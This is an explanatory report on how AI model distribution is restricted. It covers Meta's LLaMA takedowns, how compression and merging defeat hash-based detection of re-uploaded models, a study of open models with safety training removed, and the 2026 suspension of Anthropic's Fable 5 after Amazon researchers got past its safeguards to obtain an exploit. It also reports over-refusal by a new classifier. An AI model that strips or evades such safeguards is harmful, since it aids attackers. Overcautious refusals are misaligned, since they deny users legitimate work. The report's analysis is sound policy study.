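### What Meta's notices removed

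Users quickly put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked both sites to take it down. Meta based its requests on copyright, though it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. Hosts have a reason to comply anyway, because American law protects them from liability for what users upload if they act promptly on a proper notice.

Hugging Face handled one request in public. In *Legal issue(s)*, posted on the page of a Space, staff member osanseviero announced that Meta had requested the Space's removal and that Hugging Face was investigating, and invited Meta and the owner to comment there. The announcement linked to a discussion on another user's LLaMA page, but a later reply complained that the link was dead. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, meanwhile warned users not to upload the weights.

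GitHub responded much more broadly to Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March. An agent for Meta complained about a project called llama-dl and its forks, copies that GitHub records as descended from the original. The project may not have contained any weights, since its name suggests a download tool and the notice covered "facilitating the downloading" of LLaMA as well as hosting it.

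GitHub normally requires a copyright owner to investigate and list each fork separately. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains that the site used to disable a whole family of linked projects together, but that forks may differ significantly from the original. GitHub made an exception for LLaMA because the family had more than 100 members and Meta's agent had stated, after looking at a sample, that all or most of them infringed to the same extent. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories (project pages) and published it the next day.

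If each of the 403 projects had been a separate case with a 95 per cent chance of removal, the chance of removing all of them would have been about one in a billion. GitHub could remove them with one decision because it had recorded which projects were copied from which. Since nobody had checked each one, the same decision could also have disabled forks whose owners had replaced the disputed material.

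The takedown notices did not affect the torrents. By June the two senators described LLaMA as available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". That probably exaggerates how many people could use it, because the largest model takes up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but anyone with suitable machines and an internet connection could get the files.

Meta kept LLaMA off some prominent pages, and its takedown notices probably discouraged companies from openly building products on the leaked version. How much private use they prevented is unknown. The issue mattered much less in practice after July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, a better model, on terms that allowed most commercial use.

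### Recognising a re-uploaded file

To keep a removed model off its site, a host has to recognise the model when someone uploads it again. The simplest method is to compare file hashes, as 404 Media did to trace the likeness models from Civitai. Its list used SHA-256, a common standard for converting a file of any size into a 256-bit number.

A computer can check a new file's hash against a list of banned hashes almost instantly. The check produces practically no false alarms, because two different files are extremely unlikely to share a SHA-256 hash. But changing one word in the description stored inside the file changes its hash.

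A host can catch that trick by dividing the file into blocks and hashing each block separately. A 14-gigabyte file contains more than 200,000 blocks of 64 kilobytes, and a one-word change should leave nearly all of them matching. Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, already divides files into blocks of about this size to avoid storing the same data twice. A harmful derivative can share many blocks with its harmless base model, so the host would have to exclude those blocks from the ban to avoid catching the base model too.

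Neither method recognises a model that someone has compressed by quantization, the usual technique. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) defines quantization as reducing a model's precision to save space and computing power. For example, a program that rounds weights to the nearest hundredth would store both 0.0371 and 0.0412 as the whole number 4, to be read as 0.04. It does this throughout the file and saves the results in a new layout. The compressed model behaves much like the original, but the two files have no blocks in common.

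Merging can have the same effect. If someone averages a weight of 0.0371 with a weight of 0.0129 from another model, the result is 0.025, which appears in neither parent model. Some merges instead copy whole sections of a model unchanged, and block matching could still find those.

A determined host could convert a removed model into the most common formats and ban those versions too, since the same conversion program with the same settings should produce the same weights each time. It could also undo the rounding in a suspicious file and measure how close the weights are to the original's. Both would take more computing than a hash lookup, and an uploader could respond by fine-tuning the model a little before compressing it.

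The uploader may also state where a model came from. Ajibode and colleagues traced 52,227 language models on Hugging Face to only 299 base models, which suggests that a host could map many model families the way GitHub maps forks. But uploaders mentioned the type of modification in only 17 per cent of the releases, and about 41 per cent of changes to weight files appeared in neither the version name nor the documentation.

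Most of those uploaders were presumably careless rather than evasive. Someone hiding from moderators will leave the field blank or lie. But people who compress popular models for others usually want users to find their copies, and users search by the original model's name. A host could therefore find many converted copies by reading their pages.

### What Hugging Face checks

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company already checks every file that users upload, running a malware scanner each time someone saves a change to a repository. The scanner looks for harmful code in the file, not for harmful text or pictures that a model might produce. But this scan would be an obvious time to also compare the file with models the company has removed.

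It is not publicly known whether Hugging Face makes that comparison. Its visible removals of harmful models have tended to follow complaints, such as the list of deepfake models that Transformer sent it in July 2025.

Outsiders cannot easily check for copies themselves. In the forum thread *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*, a user wrote that Hugging Face had no public way to search by hash and suggested that the person asking build an index of files on their own computer. A woman who knows the hash of a model made from her photographs therefore can't use it to search the site for copies uploaded by other accounts.

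A list of Hugging Face's own removals would also have missed the models from Civitai when they first arrived, because Hugging Face had never removed them. To catch them, the two companies would have had to share hashes, as internet companies already do for known images of child abuse. Sharing hashes would work best for likeness adapters, which are small and useful as they are, so fewer people have a reason to compress them and thereby change the hash.

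### Twelve thousand repositories

The best measurements of copying come from a study of language models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards against harmful requests. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), researchers at the company 10a Labs, collected records of such models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. They used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidates, of which GPT-5 classified 30 per cent as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 repositories fell into four types.

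| Type of repository | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 | 28% |
| Compressed versions of those models | 8,164 | 66% |
| Merges with other models | 547 | 4% |
| Datasets | 178 | 1% |

Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand, so the error rate is unknown. A keyword search also misses models with innocuous names, such as the "Test model" files in the Civitai archive. The totals are best read as approximate counts of models that uploaders wanted people to find.

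The paper's main result is an average of 2.4 compressed versions for each original, based on 8,164 compressed versions and 3,471 originals. One account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 compressed versions, or more than nine each, while the rest averaged about 1.9. Many originals may have had no copies, and for those, deleting a single page could remove the model from the site.

Garcia and colleagues conclude that removing the original models "does not meaningfully reduce availability". Their multiplier alone is weak support for this, because a typical model would have just three or four pages on Hugging Face, counting the original. If each of four pages had a 95 per cent chance of removal, there would be only a 19 per cent chance that at least one survived. Hugging Face could do better because it controls all four. Copies elsewhere are a stronger reason to expect models to remain available,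 particularly those in the library of Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models on a user's own computer.

The paper does not test removal by comparing what was available before and after, though one case might have allowed it. The second-largest distributor of compressed versions, with 936 of them, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. They state that copies of its models persist elsewhere, but they do not report how many of the 936 they looked for or found. They also do not establish whether Hugging Face or the owner closed the account. Searching for each of the 936 would have directly tested the paper's central claim.

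The study suggests that the accounts producing the most compressed versions are a better target than those publishing the originals. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and 61 per cent of them had published only one, whereas three accounts were responsible for 52 per cent of the compressed versions. Removing those three accounts would still leave about 3,960 compressed versions, slightly more than one per original on average, but it would disrupt the supply more than banning hundreds of occasional uploaders.

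Banning the third-largest account would mostly delete ordinary models. The account had converted more than 26,000 models, and the study counted 364 of them (about 1.4 per cent) as having had their safeguards removed, although the paper elsewhere puts the share at 6 per cent. Hugging Face could instead require large converters to stop processing models it has removed, which would preserve the rest of their work.

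Makers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a tool that automated the work came into use, and about 338 a month afterwards. At the later rate, they could replace all 3,471 originals in just over ten months. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that making one can take as little as a few minutes. People can therefore remake a model even after every copy is gone, as long as the ordinary model it was made from is still available.

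### One removal in October 2026

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The uploader had explicitly marketed the modified version for cyberattacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) had reported in August that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control modifications once the weights were public.

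Similar models stayed online. In November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with weakened safeguards, which users could access after accepting conditions. Other accounts openly advertised models for offensive hacking, and the makers of one said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

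Hugging Face's content policy may partly explain this. It forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that rarely refuses requests was not necessarily designed for any of these, but the uploader's advertising was unusually clear evidence of intent. If Hugging Face relied on that evidence, an uploader could avoid removal by describing the same weights more blandly. The policy also doesn't explain why other models with equally plain advertising stayed up. Hugging Face was similarly inconsistent in 2023, when it removed singing models of Xi Jinping but kept similar ones of Joe Biden.

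The site's size is a weak excuse for not checking models whose safeguards have been removed. NVIDIA, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, said the site hosted more than 3 million models. But according to Stokel-Walker, only about 6,500 had tags in July indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. One employee spending five minutes on each model's page could check them all in about 14 working weeks. Checking only those that advertised hacking would take much less time.

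Deleting all 6,500 modified versions would be much harder to justify than removing only those that their makers advertise for crime, because security staff need to ask about attacks in order to stop them. According to Axios, Hugging Face said it had used an earlier GLM model to investigate a break-in because safeguards had prevented leading American models from helping. That GLM model was an ordinary release, so the episode doesn't show that anyone needs the modified versions, but it does show that refusals can obstruct defenders.

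### What removal costs a casual user

Removal may still reduce casual use by making a model harder to find and run. Kamachee and colleagues made a similar argument about deepfake tools. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from offering the finished models to everyone.

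Garcia and colleagues provide some evidence for this argument, even though they are pessimistic about removal. They found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Developers were creating about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, which can download and start a model with one command. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mentioned Ollama, while those for only 14 per cent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

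If convenience drives use, making a model less convenient should reduce its use. The timing is only a correlation, and other things changed in 2025, including how easily people could write software with AI. Applications on GitHub may also be a poor guide to private use. Still, the figures suggest that removing a model from Ollama's library would affect these developers more than removing its original page on Hugging Face.

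Compression makes removal less effective because it lets people run a model on cheaper hardware. In September 2026, the uncompressed Qwen3.8-27B took up 56 gigabytes, while a compressed version took up 12. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, that cuts the download time from about 75 minutes to 16, and the smaller version can fit on a good gaming graphics card. If a host deletes only the original, the version that most people would choose is still available.

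Both sizes appeared on Pirate Face, which offers Hugging Face models as torrents. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises that the torrents "can never be taken down" and supplies SHA-256 hashes so users can check the files against the originals.

The promise of permanence depends on volunteers, called seeders, because a torrent works only while somebody with the complete file is online to share it. The site displays how many seeders each model has. Of the eight models with a figure on its trending list, none had more than nine seeders and three had only one, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which takes up 765 gigabytes. The torrents can also fetch files from Hugging Face while the original page exists, so more people might volunteer if Hugging Face removed a model. But a large model that few people want could disappear because nobody kept a copy online.

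Hosted services weaken the argument about cost more than torrents do, because customers don't have to find the files or own a powerful computer. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that runs modified models, including versions of GLM-5.3, and offers them through a browser or an API. The company argues that security teams need to reproduce attackers' behaviour, but it had not introduced robust identity checks.

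The service is still easier to stop than a torrent, because its operator could shut it down, or a cloud or payment company it depends on could cut it off.

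## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: an order against some users shuts out all

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, never published the weights of Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, so nobody had to search for mirrors or compressed copies. In June 2026, three days after the models' release, the US government restricted foreigners' access to both. Within about five hours, Anthropic shut off both models for all users, including Americans, because it could not tell quickly enough which users were foreign.

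Anthropic released one model in two access tiers, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). General customers got Fable 5, which came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, who used it to defend computer systems.

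Fable 5 was also available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot. A person close to Anthropic said that government officials had helped test the model before its launch and had approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

### From Amazon's warning to Lutnick's letter

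Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells its models, raised the alarm. Its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays Politico's account of what followed. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the administration on Thursday 11 June, after officials had asked for feedback on the model. Senior White House staff and the Treasury secretary learned of it within a day and then tried to contact Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

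A person close to the company told Politico that officials first tried to reach Amodei around noon on Friday and that he joined them about 75 minutes later. Over three calls, they tried to persuade him to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He argued that they had misunderstood the finding.

The talks failed, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government had issued a binding order little more than a day after Jassy's warning.

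### How a rule about foreigners covered everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply. He did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. According to the text quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the licence requirement applied to any "foreign person" wherever located and to "any destination worldwide", which, read literally, included an American using Fable 5 in Paris.

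The order applied inside the United States because of the deemed export rule in American export law. Under this rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country can count as sending it to that person's home country. The order therefore also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic used the looser term "foreign national". A French engineer with a green card is a foreign national but not a foreign person, so checking passports would not have been enough to apply the rule correctly.

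Anthropic had to know each user's location and legal status. An internet address indicates an approximate location, which the user can disguise, but not citizenship. A payment card is little better, since foreigners living in America have American cards. A provider can enforce a ban on a region or a corporate owner largely from its account records, but those records don't usually include immigration status.

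API customers made the problem harder because the account holder is often a company whose software sends requests on behalf of its staff or customers, and Anthropic may not know who those people are. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that foreign employees and contractors can use a model indirectly, through internal tools and autonomous agents. Even if Anthropic had checked every account holder's passport, it would have missed these people.

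The order took effect immediately. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for all users.

That was a reasonable response on a Friday evening, when one mistake could have led to prosecution, but the risk of a mistake doesn't explain the next two weeks as well. Anthropic seems not to have restored anyone's access until the government changed the order, although Mythos 5 had few customers and the company could have asked some of the American ones to vouch for particular employees. Anthropic may have expected a quick settlement, since it called the dispute a misunderstanding on the first evening.

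### When access ended, and what happened to running work

Several companies published notices that night, which show when they told customers about the closure but not the minute at which access stopped.

| Eastern time | Time since the directive | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 12 June, 8:50 pm | 3 h 29 min | Claude's status page announces the suspension |
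| 12 June, 9:26 pm | 4 h 5 min | Amazon Web Services announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| 12 June, by 9:59 pm | 4 h 38 min | API requests for either model return an error |
| 13 June, 4:25 am | 11 h 4 min | Netlify, a web-hosting company, reports that its customers' requests to Fable 5 are failing |

The times of the first two notices come from copies in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), both kept by IsDown, a service that tracks outages. If the models kept working until about the time of the first notice, foreigners could still use them for more than three hours after the order took effect.

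GitHub (2026) announced the same day that it had suspended Fable 5 in every version of Copilot. Some businesses had probably not started using it there, because an administrator first had to turn it on. Anthropic later listed Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry among the services where it still had to restore Fable 5, so customers of those services had lost it too.

The effect on work in progress depended on the software using the model. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, API requests returned error 404 ("not found"), with a message directing users to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model that stayed available. A program that could not handle the error would have stopped. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that running sessions failed while new requests went to Opus 4.8. This was probably true of only some applications.

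Cosmic, which sells tools for managing website content, says it automatically moved every customer's Fable 5 agents to Opus 4.8 without interruption. This is the company's own account, but switching models can be as simple as changing a name in a setting. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* says the agents would stay on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 returned unless the customer switched them back, so customers who did not notice would have remained without Fable 5 after the order ended.

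Notices from intermediaries can also give a misleading date for a model's return. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that Netlify marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 became available again.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so that must be the number of people who could have used it, not the number who had. Customers also had little time to build anything that depended on it.

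### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Anthropic complied with the order but publicly disagreed with it. Export control experts told Reuters that people normally use AI models through remote access, which the export regulations do not control. One expert said the department had never before used the power it invoked, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies.

According to Harvard Law Review, Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a licence. He cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from specified countries, including China and Russia, but applied the licence requirement to foreigners from every country.

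A deemed export also requires someone to "release" technology or source code to a foreigner. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the code. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers these rules, wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. It has also classified cloud computing as a service that the rules don't cover.

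Commerce could reply that access to a model's answers lets a rival copy the model through distillation, in which a developer sends it a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But ordinary software carries a similar risk, because a skilled person can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. The regulations still exclude that version from deemed exports.

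Commerce's legal case was stronger for foreign employees of Anthropic who handle the weights, because they have the technology itself. But nearly everyone who lost access was a customer, for whom the legal basis was much weaker. Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. Bloomberg reported that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

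Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest public account from an official the following month. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

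Anthropic reported on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the experts Kessler pointed to thought well of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. That seems at odds with his answer, but both statements can be true, because strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap. CAISI may also have reached its conclusion only after the order. Its findings would help settle the matter, but the public has Anthropic's summary of them and not the evaluation Kessler described.

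The administration also complained about Anthropic's behavior. The State of AI reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or take the model down, and Amodei had declined. Anthropic thought the finding was too minor to justify a recall. The administration may have been reacting to that refusal as much as to the bypass.

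Earlier in 2026, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That is a reason to examine the order closely, but it doesn't show that officials acted in bad faith. The original warning came from Amazon, which was an investor in Anthropic and was selling Fable 5 itself, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

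On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. They had relevant expertise, though some of their companies may have wanted to use the models. Four days later, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department with questions about the order. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) calls the order a significant new use of export control powers.

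### What a suspension stops when other models can do the same

Anthropic mainly argued that customers and attackers could get the same results from other models. It reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. It also said that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an exploit, and it named eight: five older Claude models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

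If this is right, suspending Fable 5 did almost nothing to prevent the misuse that Amazon had demonstrated. Someone who wanted that exploit could open an account with OpenAI, or use one of the Claude models that Anthropic had left running. A foreign intelligence service could also download models in the Kimi K2 series whose weights Moonshot has published.

Kilcher had defended GPT-4chan with much the same argument. Legitimate users lose something whenever the closed model is better for their work, whatever the closure prevents and even if their work has nothing to do with security. A programmer who had to go back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 for long tasks lost a real advantage, while an attacker repeating Amazon's demonstration would have lost a few minutes.

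But Anthropic's test doesn't establish that the bypass was harmless. Weaker models could also find the vulnerabilities in the report, so those vulnerabilities could not show what Fable 5 would do with a harder target. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. The government needed to know whether the bypass could give users access to those stronger abilities.

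A more informative test would check whether the bypass let Fable 5 do tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot. Anthropic may have run such a test, since it says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its public account does not describe the evidence for this. Anthropic also did not say how many attempts each of the other models needed or how much help they got, which matters because a model that succeeds once in fifty tries is a poorer substitute than one that succeeds every time.

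Officials therefore had some reason to act before they knew the answer, because nobody can take back an exploit once an attacker has it. But waiting was less risky than it would have been with downloadable weights. Microsoft had to withdraw WizardLM-2 within hours to prevent copies, and failed. Anthropic could have shut off Fable 5 just as completely on Saturday, or on Monday after a weekend of testing, and watched for the technique in the meantime in the prompts and answers it keeps for up to 30 days.

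The lack of a substitute mattered most for Mythos 5. Anthropic described it as better than any other model at finding weaknesses in software, so the partners who used it for defence had no equivalent to switch to. The order was meant to keep a powerful hacking tool from hostile states, but for two weeks it also denied the tool to the people Anthropic had selected to protect important systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allies' cyber capabilities suffered from the loss of the model.

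The closure also gave competitors a selling point. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, promoted its open-weight M3 model as one that nobody could switch off centrally. The next suspension would not affect customers who change models for that reason.

### Mythos 5 returns before Fable 5

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government was relying on limits on who could use Mythos 5, and on classifiers to limit what the public could do with Fable 5. A list of approved users can replace some safeguards, but not for a product meant for everyone.

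The new letter also removed most of the difficulty over nationality by exempting the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic now only had to check whether a customer was on the list, and each customer was responsible for knowing who worked for it. If Lutnick had written the first letter this way, the Glasswing partners he trusted could have kept their access. But he reserved the right to change the list at any time, so an approved organisation could not count on remaining approved.

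Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services on 1 July and promised to re-enable it on the three big cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that a tester in Japan got an answer from the model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, at 2:50 am Eastern time that day. Two other ways of calling it there still failed. GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot the same day.

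The suspension of Fable 5 lasted a little over 18 days, about six times as long as the model had been available beforehand. When it ended, Mythos 5 was still restricted to a set of US organisations, for which Anthropic had restored access on 30 June. Although the legal requirement had ended, Anthropic was still seeking the government's agreement on access for other partners in America and abroad.

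Subscribers also got Fable 5 back on temporary terms, which were Anthropic's own commercial decision. Anthropic included the model in most paid plans until 7 July, for up to half of a customer's weekly usage, and said customers would then have to buy credits to use it. After complaints, it moved the date to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

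### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says that it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only the technique as reported, not variations designed to evade the classifier. Even a small failure rate can matter if an attacker keeps trying, but Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and that its monitoring should spot repeated attempts more easily.

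When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 already did this with some requests at launch, according to AI Central, so the change is that it now happens more often. The remedy is odd here because Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, the user may get much the same help from the weaker model.

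By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier stops Fable 5 from doing routine defensive work that many other models can do. Its security benefit is probably small, and Anthropic acknowledges that it flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. But the classifier gave the government a specific fix to cite when it lifted the controls.

Anthropic has not published a rate for these false alarms. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found coding more restricted after the model returned and had basic biology questions refused. These are individual complaints, and the biology refusals may have had another cause, since Fable 5 had safeguards for that subject from the start. According to a later Anthropic help page, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user did not write can wrongly trigger a block.

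Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It will notify officials of significant safeguard bypasses and share the new safeguards it builds in response. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and support for a common security standard across the industry. Some of these commitments continue existing work.

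The commitments fit an executive order of 2 June that asks developers to share advanced models with the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The suspension made such sharing less voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share their models this way.

Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses. It would measure how far a bypass takes the user beyond what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. Anthropic says the bypass in Amazon's report would score low on at least the first two. If there had been an agreed scale on 12 June, and someone other than the model's developer had done the scoring, both sides could have discussed more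 than whether the finding was serious.

None of the changes Anthropic announced lets it check nationality. If Commerce sent the same letter about a later model, Anthropic would probably have to shut out everyone again, unless officials exempted a list of organisations from the start.

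## Banning classes of accounts: regions, owners, competitors and abusers

Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026 because it could not tell which users were foreign. Providers often ban only one group of customers and keep serving the rest. They can do this when they can check who belongs to the group, for example by where a request comes from, who owns a company or how an account is used.

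| Ban | What the provider had to check | Notice | Published scale | Routes left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unsupported regions (2024) | Where API requests came from | 15 days | None | Microsoft's cloud, intermediaries abroad |
| Anthropic, Windsurf (2025) | Whether a rival was buying the customer | Under 5 days | None | Users' own API keys |
| Anthropic, companies under Chinese or similar control (2025) | Who owned the customer | None | Lost revenue only | Intermediaries |
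| OpenAI, Cursor (2026) | Whether a rival had bought the customer | 76 days | About 5% of Cursor's traffic | Users' own API keys, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds |
| Anthropic, copying campaigns (2026) | How the accounts behaved | Not stated | About 24,000 accounts | Replacement accounts, cloud platforms |

### Regions: OpenAI's block of July 2024

OpenAI did not officially offer its API in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao, but for a long time it enforced that rule lightly. According to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, it blocked requests when it detected an attempt to disguise their origin, but it appears to have answered other requests from unsupported countries, which also included Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

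On 24 June 2024 the company emailed users that it would take further steps to block such traffic from 9 July. Yicai Global reported that the company's list of supported places had 188 entries at the time. The 15 days' notice was enough to switch a simple application to another model, but probably not enough to test a complicated application.

Chinese developers competed for the customers. ITPro Today's *OpenAI Taking Steps to Block China’s Access to Its AI Tools* mentions notices from Alibaba and Zhipu AI that encouraged people to switch, and Baidu tried to attract them too. When a customer switched, OpenAI could no longer see what that customer was doing, and a Chinese rival gained the business.

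A provider enforces a regional ban mainly by checking the IP address that a request comes from. For an API customer, that address usually belongs to a server, which may be in a different country from both the company that runs it and the people who use it. A Beijing company that sends requests from servers in Singapore can therefore appear to be in Singapore.

Region checks can also flag legitimate developers by mistake. The Decoder described a developer who received OpenAI's warning and tried to comply by blocking visitors from unsupported regions. The developer had several API keys for different projects and couldn't find out which one had triggered the warning. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support staff said the requests came from China or Hong Kong. They apparently came from an application on Cloudflare that accounted for about 5 per cent of the traffic. Cloudflare runs customers'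 code in data centres around the world, usually close to the visitor, so a request can leave from Hong Kong even if the developer has no business there.

Closing that developer's account would have stopped the other 95 per cent of the traffic too. Blocking individual requests by address is more precise, but a European product may then fail for its few users in Hong Kong without its owner knowing why.

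The block also left other routes open. OODAloop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers* notes that people in both places had been using intermediaries to reach OpenAI's services. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, said at the time that it was not changing its offerings to eligible customers in China. OpenAI's ban therefore covered its own API but not its largest reseller. O'Brien and colleagues had advised developers to close this gap by contract.

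### Owners: Anthropic's rule of September 2025

A subsidiary in Dublin passes a regional check even if its parent company is in Beijing. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to address this in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The new rule excludes companies majority-owned by entities from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and it took effect immediately, according to The Decoder. Anthropic already barred companies based in those countries from its commercial services, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) points out, so the rule mostly affected companies elsewhere.

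Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's restriction the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had blocked access from China fourteen months earlier. The Decoder's claim that no major American AI company had made this kind of change before is easier to defend if it refers to restrictions based on ownership.

Anthropic did not say how many customers it was excluding. An executive told the Financial Times that the company wanted to limit Beijing's ability to use its technology for military and intelligence purposes, and put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

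Ownership is harder to check than location because a request doesn't show who owns the customer. The provider has to ask the customer or consult company registers, and some registers don't show who ultimately controls a firm. It also has to decide whether to count control or share of profits. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60 per cent of a Luxembourg holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a Berlin software firm. The group controls the Berlin firm because it can outvote the other shareholders at both steps, but its share of the firm's profits is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent.

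Control matters more than profit for Anthropic's purpose, because a government that can put pressure on the parent company can influence the subsidiary through it. The drawback is that the Berlin firm's staff lose Claude, even if they make accounting software and have never dealt with the Chinese group. A firm with a 49 per cent Chinese shareholder can remain a customer, even if that shareholder has a lot of influence.

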